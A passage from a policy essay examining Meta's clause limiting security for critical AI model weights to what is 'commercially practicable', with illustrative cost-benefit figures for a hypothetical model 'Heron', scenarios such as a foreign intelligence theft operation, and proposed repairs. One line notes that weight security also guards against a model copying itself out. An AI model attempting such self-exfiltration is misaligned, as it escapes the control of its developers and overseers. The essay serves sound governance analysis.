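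With these invented figures, the limit is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. If the rival's risk were 31%, the limit would fall to 10%. If the rival's risk were 4%, the same as Heron's without the delay, being overtaken would never make the delay harmful. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore say which rival it fears, how likely that rival is to overtake it, and how much worse the rival's security is.

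Developers have so far offered little evidence of this kind. Anthropic says in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Rivals also sometimes slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested pacing AI development so that society could adapt.

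China is the harder case, because its developers might not slow down when American ones do. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Both can be right, because a lead of 6 to 12 months allows a security delay of several weeks but not one of three years.

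If the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, a careful developer loses little ground in research by delaying, although it may still lose customers. But so short a postponement would do little for people who want to slow AI down. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Better protection for Heron would still be useful even if it did not slow AI progress at all.

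Theft can also cause the outcome this argument warns of. A careless company or an authoritarian state that steals Heron catches up at once, without doing the research. Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers is therefore a strong reason to spend more on protecting weights.

### One developer's security and its rivals' models

A third defence of the qualifier starts from what a thief would do if Heron were well guarded:

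1. Other developers have models with the same dangerous abilities.
2. Some of them guard those models badly.
3. A thief who cannot get Heron will take one of theirs.
4. Extra protection for Heron therefore does little for the world and is not worth a large sacrifice.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called weight security a "collective-action problem" and said that one developer's measures would lose much of their value unless the whole field adopted them. The company's April 2026 framework went further, saying that certain measures would be effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

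A calculation supports the milder version. Suppose two rivals have models as dangerous as Heron, thefts are independent, and one stolen model does as much harm as three. Then

fall in total risk = fall in Heron's risk × chance that nobody steals a rival's model

Heron's package cuts its yearly risk of theft by 6 percentage points, from 10% to 4%. If each of its two rivals also has a 10% risk, the chance that both keep their models is 81%, and the package still reduces the total risk of a theft by about 4.9 points. If each rival has a 50% risk, that chance falls to 25%, and the reduction shrinks to 1.5 points. It would shrink further if thieves who failed to get Heron turned to the rivals.

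So the argument is persuasive when rivals' models are equally dangerous and very poorly secured. A developer would need evidence of both, but companies keep most details of their security secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own conditions about competitors are met.

The argument fails while one developer is well ahead, because a thief who wants Heron's abilities can't get them elsewhere. A six-month lead could give software makers time to fix many of the flaws Heron can find. Anthropic accounts for this by promising to delay when it is clearly ahead. Meta's clause has no such rule, so Meta could invoke competition even if it had the only critical model in the world.

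Google DeepMind also points out that security protects against a model that copies itself. This is a reason to secure Heron against escape even if another company's security is poor.

### Why the limit is in the wrong place

The most direct objection to the qualifier is that Meta applies it only to critical models. Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if the harm would be devastating in scale, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A company cannot count on learning from a first mistake of that kind, so it should accept higher costs to prevent one.

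A limit based on the company's own finances does not rise with the danger to outsiders. In the earlier example, a theft would cost $200 billion in total, including $20 billion for the developer, and the package would save $12 billion in total, including $1.2 billion for the developer. If Heron were ten times as dangerous to outsiders, the total saving would rise to about $109 billion, but the developer's share would stay at $1.2 billion. An executive who looked only at the company's accounts would refuse the package in both cases.

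Critical models probably do attract the most capable thieves. That gives Meta a reason to name the thieves it does not expect to stop, but it does not justify letting cost excuse poor protection against the others.

The second objection is that the officers who interpret the clause work for Meta, which saves money if they interpret it loosely. Even honest officers may find a high estimate of the cost easier to believe than a high estimate of the risk. The framework should make loose interpretation harder by requiring the Chief AI Officer to give the Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". If that includes protecting weights, Meta could hardly call a standard protection unaffordable, but the Chief AI Officer also decides what counts as enough.

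Either fault would matter less without the other. An independent judge could apply a vague limit on cost reasonably, and it would be easier to trust a company to apply a precise limit itself.

### Honest limits and broken promises

Meta's defenders can answer that a modest promise is better than an impressive one that the company will break. GovAI made this argument for Anthropic's 2026 policy. Anthropic could have paused as promised, kept the promise but used an exception to avoid pausing, or dropped the promise and explained why. GovAI concluded that dropping it openly was best, although its first reaction had been negative.

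A strict promise can also distort the assessments that trigger it. GovAI reports Anthropic's view that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly protections or even a pause. If a critical rating automatically cost Meta billions of dollars, its officers would have a similar reason to rate Heron high instead. The qualifier weakens that incentive, which is a point in its favour.

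A company is honest about the limits of its security only if people can tell where those limits lie. The public can tell what risk remains from a statement like "We can stop criminal groups but not the best-resourced states", but not from Meta's "insofar as is commercially practicable". GovAI also warned that keeping a pause promise with an exception would reward a company for arguing that its model added little risk. Meta's qualifier carries a similar danger because it rewards Meta for arguing that protection costs too much.

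Exceptions can also become broader when a policy is revised. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, the exception applied whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would at least have had to make the case for government action if it used that exception, a requirement that Meta's clause lacks.

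Some critics doubt that a company can bind itself. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's policy change, argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The commenter recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

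The critics' point applies to all of Meta's promises, with or without the qualifier. But a company that rewrites a promise does so in public, and California's law may require it to give a reason. Meta can rely on the qualifier without telling anyone. The public would therefore get more warning if Meta had to weaken an unqualified promise than if it relied on the qualifier in an unchanged one.

### A critical model in storage

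Suppose Heron is finished, its developer has rated it critical, and development has stopped, but the weights are still on the company's drives. Meta wrote its 2025 clause for roughly this situation, and none of the three arguments gives the qualifier much support here.

The company no longer needs to serve customers or let a large team work on Heron. It can encrypt the weights, keep them on a disconnected machine in a guarded room, and divide the key among several people. A determined state might still steal them, but the company can delete them if it thinks this is likely. Strict security also wouldn't slow development, because development has already stopped. The collective-action argument would apply only if rivals had equally dangerous models, and even then cheap protection would be worth having.

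The developer may have a good reason to keep Heron. Meta's 2025 process, for example, called for staff to keep looking for safeguards, which they can hardly test on a deleted model. That justifies keeping one well-guarded copy for a few researchers, but not leaving old copies on ordinary servers to save the cost of moving them.

An absolute promise has a weakness here too, because spies may have copied Heron before the developer recognised the danger, and no later measure can undo that.

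### A known state operation

Suppose an intelligence agency warns the developer that a foreign service has made stealing Heron a top priority and may already have someone inside the company. The impossibility argument is strongest here, because the developer cannot investigate its staff as a government could and may have only days to respond. If the developer does everything it can and the service still succeeds, it would be unfair to treat it like a company that ignored the warning, but under an unlimited promise both would have failed.

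The developer can still disconnect Heron at once, cancel everyone's access and restore it person by person. Suppose this reduces the chance of theft from 50% to 20% and costs $2 billion a month in lost business. With the losses from the earlier example, the expected saving is $6 billion for the developer and $60 billion for everyone combined. The shutdown is therefore worth its cost for up to three months if only the developer's losses count, and for up to 30 months if everyone's do.

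An investigation could easily last longer than three months, since such intruders can stay hidden for years. "Commercially practicable" might then allow the company to reconnect Heron while the intruder was still inside. In this case "technically feasible" is a reasonable limit, but "commercially practicable" could do serious harm.

Deletion is less attractive here than for a model in storage, because if the foreign service already has a copy, the developer needs its own copy to find out what the service can do with the model and to help others prepare.

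### A rival about to publish equal weights

Finally, suppose a rival announces that in three months it will publish the weights of a model as capable as Heron. Once the weights are out, a thief who wants these abilities can download them. Keeping Heron secret would then mostly protect the developer's income, and Google DeepMind's framework would allow a lower level of security.

The collective-action argument is then largely right, but because protection achieves less, not because it costs more. The package saves society an expected $12 billion over a full year, but only about $3 billion if losing Heron's weights is dangerous for just three months. That is less than the package's $3.5 billion cost, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would excuse the developer from the package without a special exception for commercial hardship.

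Quick, inexpensive measures, such as cutting the number of people who can read the weights from 400 to 20, would still be worthwhile during those three months. The rival might also postpone its release or first remove dangerous material from the training data. Two models with the same average test score can differ greatly in how well they answer questions about pathogens. Heron's developer should therefore wait until the rival's model is public and test it for the same dangerous abilities before relaxing Heron's protection.

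### Possible repairs

| Repair | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name the attacker | The developer promises only what it can do, and outsiders can test it | The promise leaves out stronger thieves |
| Set a cost ceiling in advance | Officers cannot lower the limit when the bill arrives | Money spent is not proof of security |
| Appoint an outside judge | The company no longer interprets its own promise | The judge needs expertise and access to secrets |
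| Make protection a condition for proceeding | Failure has a definite consequence | Officers have a reason to underrate the model |
| Agree with other developers | Careful companies lose less ground | One company that stays out can weaken it |
| Obtain government protection | Companies gain intelligence and powers they lack | The government gains influence over the model |

The easiest fix is to name the attackers the commitment covers, which answers most of the impossibility argument. Meta could promise to stop insiders and criminal groups at the level of RAND's SL3, and say that it cannot yet promise to stop a state's largest operations. It would still need to say what it will do about those operations.

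A cost ceiling works better as a multiple of expected harm than as a share of revenue. If Meta limited spending to 10% of a model's revenue, a critical model that it had not released would have a budget of zero. If the ceiling were instead three times the expected harm prevented, counting everyone's losses, the developer would have to adopt Heron's package at any price up to $36 billion. But estimates of harm are uncertain and officers could understate them, so a minimum budget would help. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

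Letting an outside party decide would address the conflict of interest most directly. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Amodei wants the government to be able, under a defined procedure, to block releases and internal training if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports this power despite expecting "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the companies' own risks. Disputes over such decisions seem unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so immature.

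A condition for proceeding, such as the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, gives the company a reason to finish its security work. Meta already has a condition of this kind for developing a critical model, but its own officers decide when it is met. A condition doesn't protect weights that already exist, so the company also has to promise how it will store them or that it will delete them. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would require less judgement about whether a model is safe. But a cap would not protect models that companies had already built.

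An agreement among developers is the natural answer to both arguments about competition. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by taking fewer precautions whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Weight security is only partly like this, because each company also wants to protect its own investment. Axios reports that some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and that one of them, Leo Gao, wrote that companies "must coordinate" to survive. An agreement could also make security cheaper, because under Anthropic's recommendations, developers that accept a credible common regime would not have to treat each other as possible thieves.

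Companies can also influence each other without an agreement. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Amodei is an interested party, and this approach works only for practices that recruits can see, while most security measures are secret.

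Government protection matters most against states. *AI Security Priorities* says that no company can handle state threats alone, and the leaders it consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important task. They also wanted governments to share classified warnings with developers. Thiergart and colleagues expect that some protections may eventually need government involvement. But deterrence has limits because a government cannot punish a theft that nobody has noticed. Officials who help guard Heron might also expect a say in how the company uses it.

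These repairs work better together. Meta could replace its clause with something like this:

> We will protect every critical model against insiders, criminal groups and standard operations by state agencies. Until an outside reviewer confirms this protection, we will keep the model offline and will not develop it further. If we cannot protect it even offline, we will delete it. Against more capable thieves, we will adopt every feasible measure that costs less than three times the harm it prevents, counting harm to everyone. We will publish how many measures we reject.

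Such a clause would require secure storage for a finished model. Meta would not be in breach if a state's largest operation succeeded despite every reasonable defence. If a rival published the weights of an equally dangerous model, Meta would have less of a duty to guard against the most capable thieves, because further protection would prevent less harm. Meta might also want the fixed standard to end once a reviewer had confirmed that the public model was as dangerous as its own.

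Meta could adopt this wording at its next annual review of the framework, without its rivals' consent or a new law. It would have to find a qualified reviewer and might have to keep a valuable model offline for months. A company unwilling to accept those burdens could still state which thieves it expects to stop and report each time it rejects a measure because of cost.
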